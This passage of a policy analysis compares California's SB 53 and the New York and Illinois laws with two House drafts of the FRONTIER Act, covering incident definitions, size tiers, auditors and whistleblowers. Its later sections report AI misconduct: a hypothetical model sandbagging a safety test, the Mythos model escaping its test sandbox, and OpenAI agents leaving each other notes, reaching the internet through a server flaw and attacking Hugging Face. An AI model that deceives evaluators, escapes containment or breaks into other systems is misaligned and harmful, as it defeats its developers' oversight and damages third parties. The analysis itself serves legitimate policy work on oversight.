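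The drafters were less careful with the list of topics that a framework must cover. The state laws require a developer to describe how it applies mitigations, the measures that reduce a risk its tests have found. Neither House list includes this topic, although two later items refer to "such mitigation" as if it did. A company could cover every listed topic without explaining what it does about a dangerous test result. The FRONTIER Act still defines a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, and the new Under Secretary of Commerce could add the topic by regulation, but it would be safer for Congress to restore it in the bill itself.

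The July bill also dropped the topic of managing catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its own models, which the June draft had kept. The June wording mentioned a model circumventing an oversight mechanism. Large developers would still have to send the government regular summaries of these risks, but the public would no longer see how the developers manage them.

Two other changes would let companies tell the public less than they can under SB 53. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both House texts forbid only knowingly false statements, and only in a transparency report, so a misleading claim in a framework or at a press conference would not break the rule. The July bill also lets a developer redact anything that would expose its "risk-prevention mechanisms." A framework mostly describes those mechanisms, so a company could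 try to redact most of it. The federal government would see more than the states do, however, because the developer would have to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, while the state laws only require the developer to keep one.

The July House bill fixed some of the problems in the June draft, which came seven weeks earlier. The state definition of catastrophic risk requires the deaths or losses to come from a single incident. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed that the June draft left out this requirement, so thousands of small frauds that added up to $1 billion might have counted as a catastrophe. The draft also left out the exclusion for a fall in a company's share price. The July bill restored both limits and added cyber weapons to the list of weapons that a model might help someone build.

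### The incident clause

The definition of a critical safety incident changed more than any other borrowed clause:

| | SB 53 | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, including theft | Only if it causes death or injury | Always | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or injury | Always | Always |
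| Model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | Yes | No | Yes |
| Failure of risk-mitigation measures | No | Yes | No |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Discovers the incident | Has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Report goes to | Cal OES | CAISI | Under Secretary |

Under the June draft, the government would have learned about stolen weights and escaped models much sooner than under the state laws, because nobody had to be hurt before a report was due. But the draft left out deception. Suppose a model deliberately performs badly on a safety test so that its developer will release it. The developer still controls the model and nobody has copied the weights, so two of the draft's three categories would not apply.

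The third category, "a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures," might have covered the deception. But the draft did not limit the category to catastrophic risks, so it might also have covered nearly everything else. Users get past chatbots' safety filters every day, and a company could have had to report each case. An office that receives thousands of trivial reports will probably take longer to notice a serious one.

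The July bill deleted that category, restored the states' wording on deception, kept the June draft's early reporting of theft and loss of control, and adopted Illinois's 72-hour clock. Its reporting rule is better than any that a state has enacted. But the wrong-file problem remains, and it could be expensive because the bill's daily penalties apply to late reports.

The rule for emergencies needs more work. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. That period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which could be later than the reasonable belief that starts the ordinary 72-hour period. The ordinary duty to report to the Under Secretary also applies "except as provided in" the emergency paragraph, which doesn't mention the Under Secretary. A developer could argue that it doesn't have to report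 the most dangerous incidents to the Under Secretary if it has told a law enforcement agency. Congress could prevent that by requiring both reports.

A developer that monitors its models badly also benefits from the July clock, because it may never learn the facts that would support a reasonable belief and so may never have to report. Adding "or should have learned" would remove this advantage. Near misses also go unreported. If a security team blocks an attempt to copy a model's weights, no one has gained unauthorized access, so the government won't hear about the attempt. Reports of failed attempts could warn other developers, but they would need a limit because large companies block attacks constantly.

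The text of Trahan's November update might settle these questions, but the release carried by Targeted News Service only summarizes it. A rushed committee shouldn't draft a statute from a summary, because a few words can determine whether a company must report. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, has differences from the bill that are harmless in a summary but would matter in a statute. It describes catastrophic risk as "50+" deaths or serious injuries, while the bill requires more than 50, and it omits unauthorized modification of weights from the bill's list of incidents.

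### New size tiers and larger penalties

The state laws separate large developers from the rest by a single number, $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The June draft kept that number and added a lower one, so that a company with $50 million or less in revenue was not a frontier developer at all. The July bill replaced both with tests that also count spending on AI:

| | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
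|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Framework, yearly compliance audit, ownership filing |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuous assessment by a licensed auditor |

Counting spending makes sense because a young company can train a powerful model long before it earns much. A start-up that earns $20 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years would not be a large developer under any state law, but it would be one under the July bill and would have to write a framework.

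The new test would also remove some companies from the large category. A software firm that earns $600 million a year and has spent $800 million on AI in three years counts as large in California, New York and Illinois but would not under the July bill. If the federal law displaced the state laws, that firm would no longer have to publish a framework. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion and sold nothing would not count as large under any of these laws or bills, because all of them require some revenue.

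Both House texts may contain a loophole in how they add up a corporate group's money. They count a developer together with its affiliates, but define an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary." Read literally, this excludes a parent company that owns an AI laboratory directly, so the parent's money would not count toward the laboratory's tier. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would close the loophole.

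Federal penalties would also apply to the smaller developers that are exempt from the main state penalties. Under the July bill, any frontier developer, even a nonprofit with no revenue, could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the transparency and reporting rules. The penalty for operating without an ownership statement, which applies only to large developers, would rise from $1,000 a day in New York and Illinois to $10,000.

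The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the June draft's penalties, which accumulated daily, may be less stringent than the states'. It reasons that New York and Illinois allow $3 million for later violations, and that no state law clearly caps a continuing violation at $1 million a day. That would matter if a state could prove many separate violations on the same day. For a single long-running breach, the daily federal penalty would be much heavier.

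### An agency to run the law

SB 53 sends incident reports to an existing state emergency office. Congress would have to name a federal recipient, and the two House texts chose different ones. The June draft would have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies, and made it a regulator. The Commerce Department would have had 60 days to establish the new center and another three months to appoint a director. The center could have charged fees to auditors and large developers, and the department could have paid the center's technical experts as much as the vice president earns. The higher salary cap matters because the center would have had to compete for staff with the companies it supervised.

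The July bill assigns a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write regulations, license auditors and read incident reports, but it leaves out most of the support in the June provisions. It authorizes no money and gives the office no special hiring powers. The only fee it requires covers the cost of handling ownership statements. Unless Congress funded the office in another bill, it would have to rely on whatever the Commerce Department could spare. Congress could easily restore the June provisions on pay and fees.

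The choice of an Under Secretary also raises a constitutional question that a state legislature does not face. Congress can let the head of a department appoint lower-ranking federal officers, but the most senior ones need Senate confirmation. The July bill lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary alone, gives the Under Secretary power to issue binding rules, and does not say whether the Secretary can overrule them. A company could ask a court to strike down the rules by arguing that the Under Secretary needed Senate confirmation. The government would probably answer that the Secretary supervises the Under Secretary in practice. Requiring Senate confirmation would avoid the dispute, but it could leave the post empty for months.

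Losing such a case would do more damage if the federal law had already displaced the state laws. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws with a federal version that might not survive review.

### What happens if the rules are late

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to issue three sets of regulations: the minimum requirements for frameworks, the licensing rules for auditors, and the criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is big enough to trigger new duties. Each set would have to go through notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments and responds to them. This often takes a year or more for a disputed rule, and the Under Secretary would start with no staff.

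If the deadline passed without rules, companies would still have to publish a framework and arrange a compliance audit within a year of the bill's enactment, but they would have no federal minimum to meet, as is the case under SB 53 now. Incident reporting is more vulnerable to delay because developers must send their reports through a system that the Under Secretary has 180 days to create, and the bill provides no other way to submit them in the meantime. In an emergency law, Congress could name an existing office to receive reports from the day the president signs it.

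Rulemaking could also have clarified the wording, but the July bill limits it. The June draft let the Commerce Department issue any regulations necessary to carry out the transparency and reporting section. The July bill instead lists the subjects the Under Secretary may make rules on, and the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the authority as "narrow." The list does not include defining terms such as "loss of control." If companies disagreed about whether a model that briefly left its test environment was out of control, the Under Secretary could issue guidance, but a court would have to decide.

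### Keeping incident reports confidential

The states exempt incident reports from their own public records laws. Those exemptions wouldn't apply to a federal agency, so a federal statute needs its own exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request documents from federal agencies.

The June draft's exemption was far too broad. It covered information that companies gave CAISI in connection with the center's duties, and it barred any government from using that information "to regulate an activity of such entity." Those duties included receiving audit results and referring problems to the Attorney General. A company whose audit revealed a violation could have argued that no government could act on it.

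The July bill has a narrower exemption, which covers only the assessment reports and supporting materials connected with licensed auditors, not incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal risk or unredacted copies of frameworks. The bill requires the Under Secretary to keep reports secure and limit access to staff who need them, and FOIA's existing exemptions for trade secrets and classified information would cover part of the contents. But a company deciding how much to write about a newly discovered weakness will want more certainty. Extending the auditors' exemption to the reporting section would provide it.

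### Licensed auditors

The federal drafts depart furthest from SB 53 on audits, since California requires none. The June draft required every large developer to hire a licensed independent verification organization to check whether the company was following the rules and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill separates the two jobs. A large developer would hire an ordinary outside auditor once a year to check that it follows its framework, on terms close to those in Illinois. Only very large developers would need a licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

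The split should help the new system start, because few organizations can yet judge whether a frontier model is safe enough. An applicant for a license would submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, proposed subcontractors, staff qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. An auditor whose methods became obsolete would lose its license.

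The July bill also fixed a deadline that could have been impossible to meet. The June draft required large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year of enactment, whether or not the government had licensed one. In the July version, the duty starts one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first organization with capacity to take a client. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and the first license came a year later, a very large developer would have until January 2029 to hire an auditor, and the first report might not arrive until that summer. If the Under Secretary never issued a license, the duty would never take effect.

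The July bill would also give licensed auditors nationwide immunity, which no state could grant. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, they would be immune from lawsuits under both federal and state law. The only exception is for death or serious injury caused by the auditor's willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An auditor that had followed the bill and the government's rules could not be found to have committed willful misconduct.

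Some protection makes sense because a small firm could not survive a lawsuit over thousands of deaths, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Without a limit on liability, there might be no auditors. But in Illinois, Bullock expected only the threat of a lawsuit to discourage companies from hiring lenient auditors. The July bill removes most of that threat and relies on the Under Secretary to revoke licenses instead. If Congress copied the immunity into an emergency law without the licensing rules, auditors would have little to fear from either courts or regulators.

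### Whistleblower protection

The June draft protected employees who report misconduct, but the July bill does not. Critics of the two drafts agree that this is a loss but disagree about how much the June provision was worth. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes it as the draft's best-thought-out provision, because it covered the whole industry, had no expiration date and gave employees rights that a contract could not take away. Bullock calls the same draft's lack of effective protection "a serious defect," because the provision covered only people who report a violation of federal law.

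Both descriptions can be right, since one concerns who was protected and the other concerns what they could report. A janitor at an AI company would have been covered for reporting a crime, while a safety researcher who reported a dangerous but legal experiment would not have been. Much risky frontier research is legal, so this limit on what employees could report is a serious gap. Bullock recommends the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, which would also protect employees who tell the government about a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security.

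Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the July bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. That is slightly overstated, because the bill lets any member of the public, which would include employees, confidentially report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. However, the bill does not penalize a company that fires an employee for reporting. Staff in California and Illinois would probably keep their state protections, but a researcher at a laboratory in Texas would have to rely on other law.

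### Errors in the July text

The July bill numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, but its cross-references use letters. The definition of a frontier developer depends on computing power set out in "subsection (l)," and the Under Secretary's power to change the thresholds cites subsections (l), (o) and (v). None of these subsections exists. The letters correspond to the numbers in alphabetical order, so (l) is the twelfth definition, "frontier model." The drafters probably changed the numbering and forgot to update the references. A judge would almost certainly match the letters to the right definitions, but a company facing a penalty of $1 million a day would have every reason to contest the point in court.

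Moving sentences between laws caused other errors. The July bill requires "the summaries described in this subsection" to be machine-readable. Illinois has the same rule for the summaries of risk assessments it requires, but the federal subsection doesn't describe any summaries. The bill is also meant to stop state attorneys general from suing over violations that the US Attorney General is already pursuing, but in the transparency section this provision cites the paragraph on state lawsuits instead of the one on federal lawsuits. The June draft had that reference right but a different one wrong, which the July bill corrected.

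The rule that the Under Secretary may raise thresholds but not lower them is harder to explain as a typing mistake. It conflicts with the bill's instruction to set each threshold at the level that best captures dangerous models and their developers, accounting for advances in algorithms and hardware. Those advances will often be a reason to lower the computing threshold. The July bill also dropped a June provision, similar to one in California, that required yearly advice to Congress on updating the definitions. The agency would therefore have no duty to warn Congress that the threshold had become too high.

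These errors remained after seven weeks of revision. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, quoted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, praised the bill by saying it "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend." That seems fair, since the July text improved on the June draft in most respects. Congress would probably make more errors in a bill it passed within days of an incident.

Courts can repair some of these drafting errors. A judge can read "subsection (l)" as the twelfth definition, because only one reading makes sense, but can't add a missing topic to the framework list or let the Under Secretary lower a threshold that the statute only allows to be raised. Reviewers of an emergency bill should therefore spend their limited time looking for duties that have been dropped, and leave most of the numbering for later correction. Comparing the bill line by line with SB 53 would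 be a quick way to find the missing duties.

Changing fewer words would also help. The House drafters rewrote many state provisions that would have worked unchanged, and that caused several of the losses. Congress needs new text for the agency, the confidentiality of reports, the licensing of auditors and the starting dates. It could write those parts now and keep the state wording for most of the rest.

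### A bill about incidents only

Congress could also pass a much smaller bill, such as the AI Incident Reporting Act introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*. In June 2026, PYMNTS reported that what appears to be the same proposal would require companies to disclose unauthorized access to model weights and incidents involving possible chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

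Unlike the state incident rules, Moran's bill requires companies to report dangerous capabilities. If a company's tests showed that a new model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, the company would have to tell the government even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the state laws, the company would disclose that result to the public in a transparency report when it released the model, or to a state office in a summary of internal risks.

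The Senate also has a narrow bill. S. 5061, introduced with Democratic support on July 21, 2026, aims to improve how the government tracks and processes AI security and safety incidents, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5061 (119th)* (2026). The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee.

A bill of this kind needs a definition, a deadline, an office to receive the reports, a penalty and a FOIA exemption. It doesn't need licensed auditors or minimum standards for frameworks, so fewer of its duties would have to wait for regulations. It could also go to fewer committees than the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

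Incident reports are much less useful without a safety framework to compare them with. An official who reads that a model evaded its monitoring will want to know what monitoring the company had promised and whether it was in place. For now, California's SB 53 makes large developers publish that information. If Congress passed only an incident law and left SB 53 in force, federal officials could read a company's California framework alongside its federal report.

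## What carrying out the state laws has shown

The framework a company publishes under California's SB 53 would help a federal official only if it contained useful information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and eleven months later the published frameworks are uneven. Much of the other material produced under the law is confidential. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until 2027, so they have no record yet.

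| What SB 53 requires | Where it goes | What the public can see in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Developer's website | The text, apart from redactions |
| Transparency report for each new model | Developer's website | The text, apart from redactions |
| Critical safety incident reports | Cal OES | Nothing until the first yearly summary, in 2027 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Cal OES | Nothing |
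| Yearly review of three definitions | State legislature | Nothing until the first report, due by January 1, 2027 |

### Frameworks that comply but explain little

A California Assembly committee analysis explained that under SB 53, developers need only describe "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks.

Bullock criticized xAI's barebones framework but believes the company still complies with the law. xAI's competitors typically publish much more detail, and Bullock treats their level of detail as the industry standard. xAI published so little even though its founder, Elon Musk, often warns in public about existential risks from superintelligence.

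This is one researcher's reading, without scores, so it doesn't measure how far apart the companies are. It also covers only what xAI wrote, and the company's actual precautions could be better or worse. But one thin framework that satisfies SB 53 is enough to show the weakness in the law's text.

Congress could fix this with minimum content rules. It could require each framework to state, for every catastrophic risk, which tests the company runs, what result would trigger stronger safeguards, what those safeguards are, and who may approve a release after a bad result. An official could check that all four items were there without judging whether the safeguards were good enough. The FRONTIER Act leaves minimum requirements to later regulations, so a short list in the statute would also cover the months before those regulations arrive.

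Some advocates wanted more than this even before SB 53 took effect. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that federal agencies should be able to set formal standards, including minimum safety measures, and enforce them. The xAI example concerns disclosure, so it supports content rules more directly than it does safety standards.

John Bailey defends the lighter approach in AEI's October 2026 report on the three laws. He considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a good reason not to write a particular biological weapons test into a statute, since the test might be obsolete within a year, but a weaker reason to let a company avoid naming the test it uses now.

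SB 53 may not deserve much credit for the better frameworks either. CSIS notes that twenty leading AI companies signed the voluntary Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for California's reporting portal, similarly says that the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry best practice, although not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

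Good frameworks in 2026 are therefore poor evidence that the law works. A better test would compare each company's 2025 framework with its later ones to see which commitments it added, weakened or dropped. A federal law could make that easier by requiring developers to keep every earlier version online.

### What happens to an incident report

Developers and members of the public report incidents through one online portal on the website of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, a unit of Cal OES. Large developers also use it to send their summaries of risks from internal use. California therefore didn't need a new agency to start receiving reports, which somewhat supports naming an existing federal office in an emergency law, at least until a permanent office is ready.

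The statute requires the incident report form to include only the basic facts of the event and whether it was associated with internal use of a model, according to the text on CounselStack. The statute doesn't require the developer to name the safeguard that failed, say whether the danger is continuing or send a fuller account later.

A brief first report makes sense when a company is still trying to contain the problem. Congress could keep that requirement and add a second report, due perhaps 30 days later, on the cause, the damage and the repairs. Without the second report, an agency could hear about a model's escape quickly but never find out how it happened.

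Nobody outside government can say how many reports California has received. Cal OES gave no count on its page as of August 2026, and the first yearly summary isn't due until 2027. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives a deadline of January 1, 2027, while McGuireWoods (2025) says only that the summaries begin in 2027. Under the second reading, the first summary could arrive most of a year later. Federal drafters should set an exact date and probably require quarterly counts.

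Johnson (2025), a reporter at CalMatters, pointed out that the public also won't learn from the anonymized summary which models were involved. Because so few companies train frontier models, Cal OES may have to remove a lot of detail to stop readers from guessing. A federal agency could publish the type and severity of each incident at first, then name the company once it has fixed the weakness.

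If Cal OES reports few or no incidents for 2026, that won't mean that little went wrong. State officials said that the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Congress could require the agency to count the submissions it rejected as well as those it accepted, since the rejected ones would show where the definition of an incident is too narrow.

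California is still deciding how to run the system. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, treats the sorting of incident information and the level of detail in frameworks as open choices. It recommends ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Staff will matter for that work. One of the report's writers has since joined Cal OES, which suggests the office is recruiting people who know the subject. Two other contributors now work at Anthropic and OpenAI. A federal office would compete with the same employers for staff, which is another reason to restore the special pay that the July House bill dropped.

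### The complaint about OpenAI's Astra models

In September, the AI watchdog The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI may have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

This remains an allegation, but it illustrates how SB 53 should work. No official told OpenAI to promise those assessments. SB 53 makes a promise binding, though, once the company puts it in its framework. A case would probably depend on what OpenAI promised, in which document, and whether the promise covered these models.

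SB 53 gives companies an incentive to keep their frameworks vague. When a company commits to specific assessments, watchdogs can check whether it did them and the attorney general can enforce the commitment. Violations are much harder to catch when a framework is as general as xAI's. If SB 53 penalizes only the more forthcoming companies, their lawyers will advise them to promise less. Minimum content rules would reduce that problem by requiring every large developer to make specific commitments.

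Missing documents should also be easier to spot. Congress could require companies to release each new model with a short checklist of every assessment their framework calls for, linking to the results or giving a reason for leaving them out. A regulator could then find a gap on the day of release, without waiting for a nonprofit to compare the company's documents.

The Midas Project can't sue OpenAI for SB 53's main penalties, because only the attorney general can. If Congress keeps that restriction, it could at least require the federal agency to answer a documented complaint within a fixed period. Otherwise a plausible allegation can go unanswered for months while the company keeps releasing models.

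### California sued OpenAI under older laws

In his most prominent action of 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30. The state was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

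Bonta sued on November 16. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored signs that agents had left their test environment, and failed to follow its own internal policies. These allegations overlap with SB 53's rules on misleading statements and on developers' failure to follow their own frameworks. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a breach of another statute can count as an unlawful business practice, so SB 53 could still matter in the case.

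The remedies are quite different from SB 53's. Bonta wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The $2,500 penalty is far below SB 53's $1 million maximum, but the total could still be large, depending on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents once each against both defendants, OpenAI would owe $400,000. If it counted every customer whom OpenAI misled, the total could be much larger.

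For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders probably matter more than the fines, because a fine doesn't fix an insecure test environment. A federal law should let the enforcing official ask a court to order specific changes even when the danger isn't urgent enough for an emergency suspension.

The investigation also revealed incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, Xinhua reported, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, or about a third. SB 53 doesn't require companies to publish every loss of control, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI broke that law.

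Even the state had trouble getting details. The California Department of Justice says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes the state's overall account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and worked constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

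Whoever is right about the subpoenas, the dispute shows why a federal reporting law should require a developer to preserve its logs after an incident and give the agency a right to inspect them by a fixed date. Investigators who receive only the company's summary can't check whether it left anything out.

OpenAI also maintains that it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. This strengthens the case for counting the reporting deadline from when a developer should have known about an incident, and for requiring large developers to describe how they monitor agents during testing.

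This kind of enforcement may be unusually easy in California. Many of the leading developers are based there, and the state's Department of Justice already had broad consumer protection powers. A similar investigation of a California company might take Illinois or New York longer. A federal agency would have national reach, but its officials might be less willing to sue.

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits have also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite a series of actions by AI agents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. They want court orders rather than penalties. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that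 they lost money or property, which could be difficult for advocacy groups.

The two House texts spare generally applicable state laws, so lawsuits like these two should survive preemption if Congress passes something similar. But if a California judge ordered OpenAI to report every future escape to the state, OpenAI could argue that the order was a state incident reporting requirement and that Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act preempted it. Congress could prevent that argument by specifying that courts may still issue such orders under general consumer protection and nuisance law.

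### No known court test of the state laws

So far, there is no publicly known suit against SB 53 or the RAISE Act by a company or by the federal task force that President Trump's December 2025 order created to bring such challenges. Dunne wrote in July that the order had rolled back or narrowed legislation in several states, including Colorado, Utah and Texas, while California, New York and Illinois had gone ahead with theirs.

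A year without a legal challenge is weak evidence that SB 53 is constitutional, because its duties are light and a company that already publishes a framework has little to gain from suing. New York's law isn't yet in force. A stricter federal version would give companies more reason to go to court.

Congress can limit the damage from a successful First Amendment challenge. Courts are usually more willing to uphold rules that make companies disclose plain facts about a product than rules that make them express opinions. A drafter could put duties to report facts, such as test results and incident dates, in a separate section from any duty to judge whether a risk is acceptable. The bill should also state that the rest of the law survives if a court strikes down one part.

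### Costs and the yearly review

There is still no reliable public estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. A company's total spending on its framework would overstate the cost, because most large developers wrote one before the law required it. A federal agency could instead collect figures in the first year on the extra spending for legal review, new documents and reporting, separately for small and large developers. Congress could then drop duties that cost a lot and from which officials learned little.

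OpenAI's behavior is a rough clue to the burden on the largest companies. In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it said that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), although it had originally opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI would be unlikely to ask for more rules if it found the existing ones crippling. But it had an obvious reason to look cooperative that month, and its request is not evidence about costs for a start-up.

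The process for updating SB 53 has also begun. For its first report on the definitions, the California Department of Technology would consider only public comments received before June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on July 21, too late for any of those comments to address it, although the department must also assess recent evidence itself.

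The required yearly review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, even though that definition has caused the most trouble in practice. A federal law should add it to the review and reopen comments after a major event.

The Department of Technology also has to consider whether outsiders can verify which companies the law covers. This is difficult now because SB 53's coverage depends partly on computing power, which developers might not disclose, and the law doesn't require them to register. The ownership statements due in New York and Illinois could partly solve this by showing which companies think they are large frontier developers. Congress could go further and publish a list of covered companies.

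Any federal definition would affect California's law, because the department must align its recommendations with federal law as far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes. If Congress hurried and chose a poor threshold, that threshold could end up in the state law, even if Congress had meant only to set a minimum.

### New York and Illinois start in 2027

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services starts work on January 1, 2027, when the first Illinois rules also take effect. Both states will need systems ready that day to accept the ownership statements that large developers must have on file. If either state is late, companies will need to know whether they can continue operating. A federal bill with a similar filing rule should let a developer keep operating until the agency can accept its statement.

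New York chose a financial regulator to carry out its frontier AI law, which could help other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing confidential safety reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials in a state without a frontier AI law could then learn about a threat to their own hospitals or power grid.

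Nobody has tried this with AI reports, and each additional recipient gives hackers another place to steal them from. Congress could still build on the idea by authorizing a secure federal channel to the states. The FRONTIER Act would send incident reports to attorneys general who opt in, but the officials who run a state's emergency response may need them sooner.

Illinois has more time to prepare for audits, which begin in 2028. Its law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have "demonstrated competence." Bullock considers these phrases too vague to guarantee a functional system. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of the detailed standards accountants use to check a company's finances, and developers and auditors have about a year to agree on one.

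Congress could use that year to have CAISI run trial audits with companies that volunteer. The trials could show how much access an auditor needs, how long the work takes and whether two auditors reach the same conclusion about the same company. If Congress instead copied the Illinois audit duty in 2027, it would be adopting a system that no state had yet put into practice.

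## Whether the state definitions cover the incidents that could prompt a law

When AI agents began breaking into other companies' systems in 2026, California's SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws that could have required a report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so checking whether California's definition covers these incidents also checks the other two.

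Under that definition, companies had no clear duty to report any of the year's most alarming events, even assuming that every model involved passed the computing threshold:

| Event in 2026 | Reportable to Cal OES? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos's hacking ability, April | No | Anthropic announced it |
| Mythos's escape from a test system, April | Almost certainly not | Anthropic described it in a system card |
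| Federal restriction on Fable 5, June 12 | Apparently not | Anthropic had to withdraw the model |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, July | Arguable, but Cal OES said no | Hugging Face announced a breach, then OpenAI explained it |
| Three intrusions by Claude models, from April | No | Anthropic published an account |

No public record shows that either company reported any of these events to Cal OES under SB 53, but California keeps these reports confidential, so one may exist.

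### Dangerous abilities in Mythos and Fable 5

Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos disclosed what the model could do, not harm it had caused. SB 53's four categories of critical safety incident all describe events, so discovering a dangerous ability doesn't count. The law covers abilities through transparency reports and quarterly summaries of internal risk, so a company that discovered such an ability on January 2 could wait until the end of March to tell the state.

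In August, OpenAI said its upcoming Astra model had reached a safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, according to Fortune (2026). The company paused some internal work on the model, but reaching a threshold isn't a critical safety incident under the state definitions either.

An early version of Mythos also escaped from an isolated test system after a researcher challenged it to break out and send a message. It sent the message and then built a multistep route to the wider internet, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026) adds that the model published details of its actions online.

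No injuries were reported, so only the deception category could apply to that escape. The category excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit, and the researcher had asked for an escape. Nobody had asked Mythos to publish anything, so the exclusion might not cover the posts. But Mythos emailed its tester and described its methods online, so it was hardly deceiving its developer.

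The government acted on Fable 5 before any known harm. According to Bullock, a vulnerability in the model motivated the June export restriction, and people disagree about how serious the vulnerability was. The restriction isn't an incident under SB 53. The vulnerability would be one only if it had led to one of the events the law lists, and Bullock mentions none.

The episode shows another weakness in the transparency rules. If someone finds a serious flaw a month after a model's release, the company doesn't have to revise its published risk summary or tell the state. The problem in this episode apparently surprised federal officials, and a federal law copied from SB 53 wouldn't have required anyone to warn them.

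### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. The attack on it followed two months of smaller warnings inside OpenAI, which the technical report by OpenAI sets out:

- **May 12 and 13:** Agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, an internal server meant to supply them with software packages.
- **May 26:** By this date, agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of the activity at around this time.
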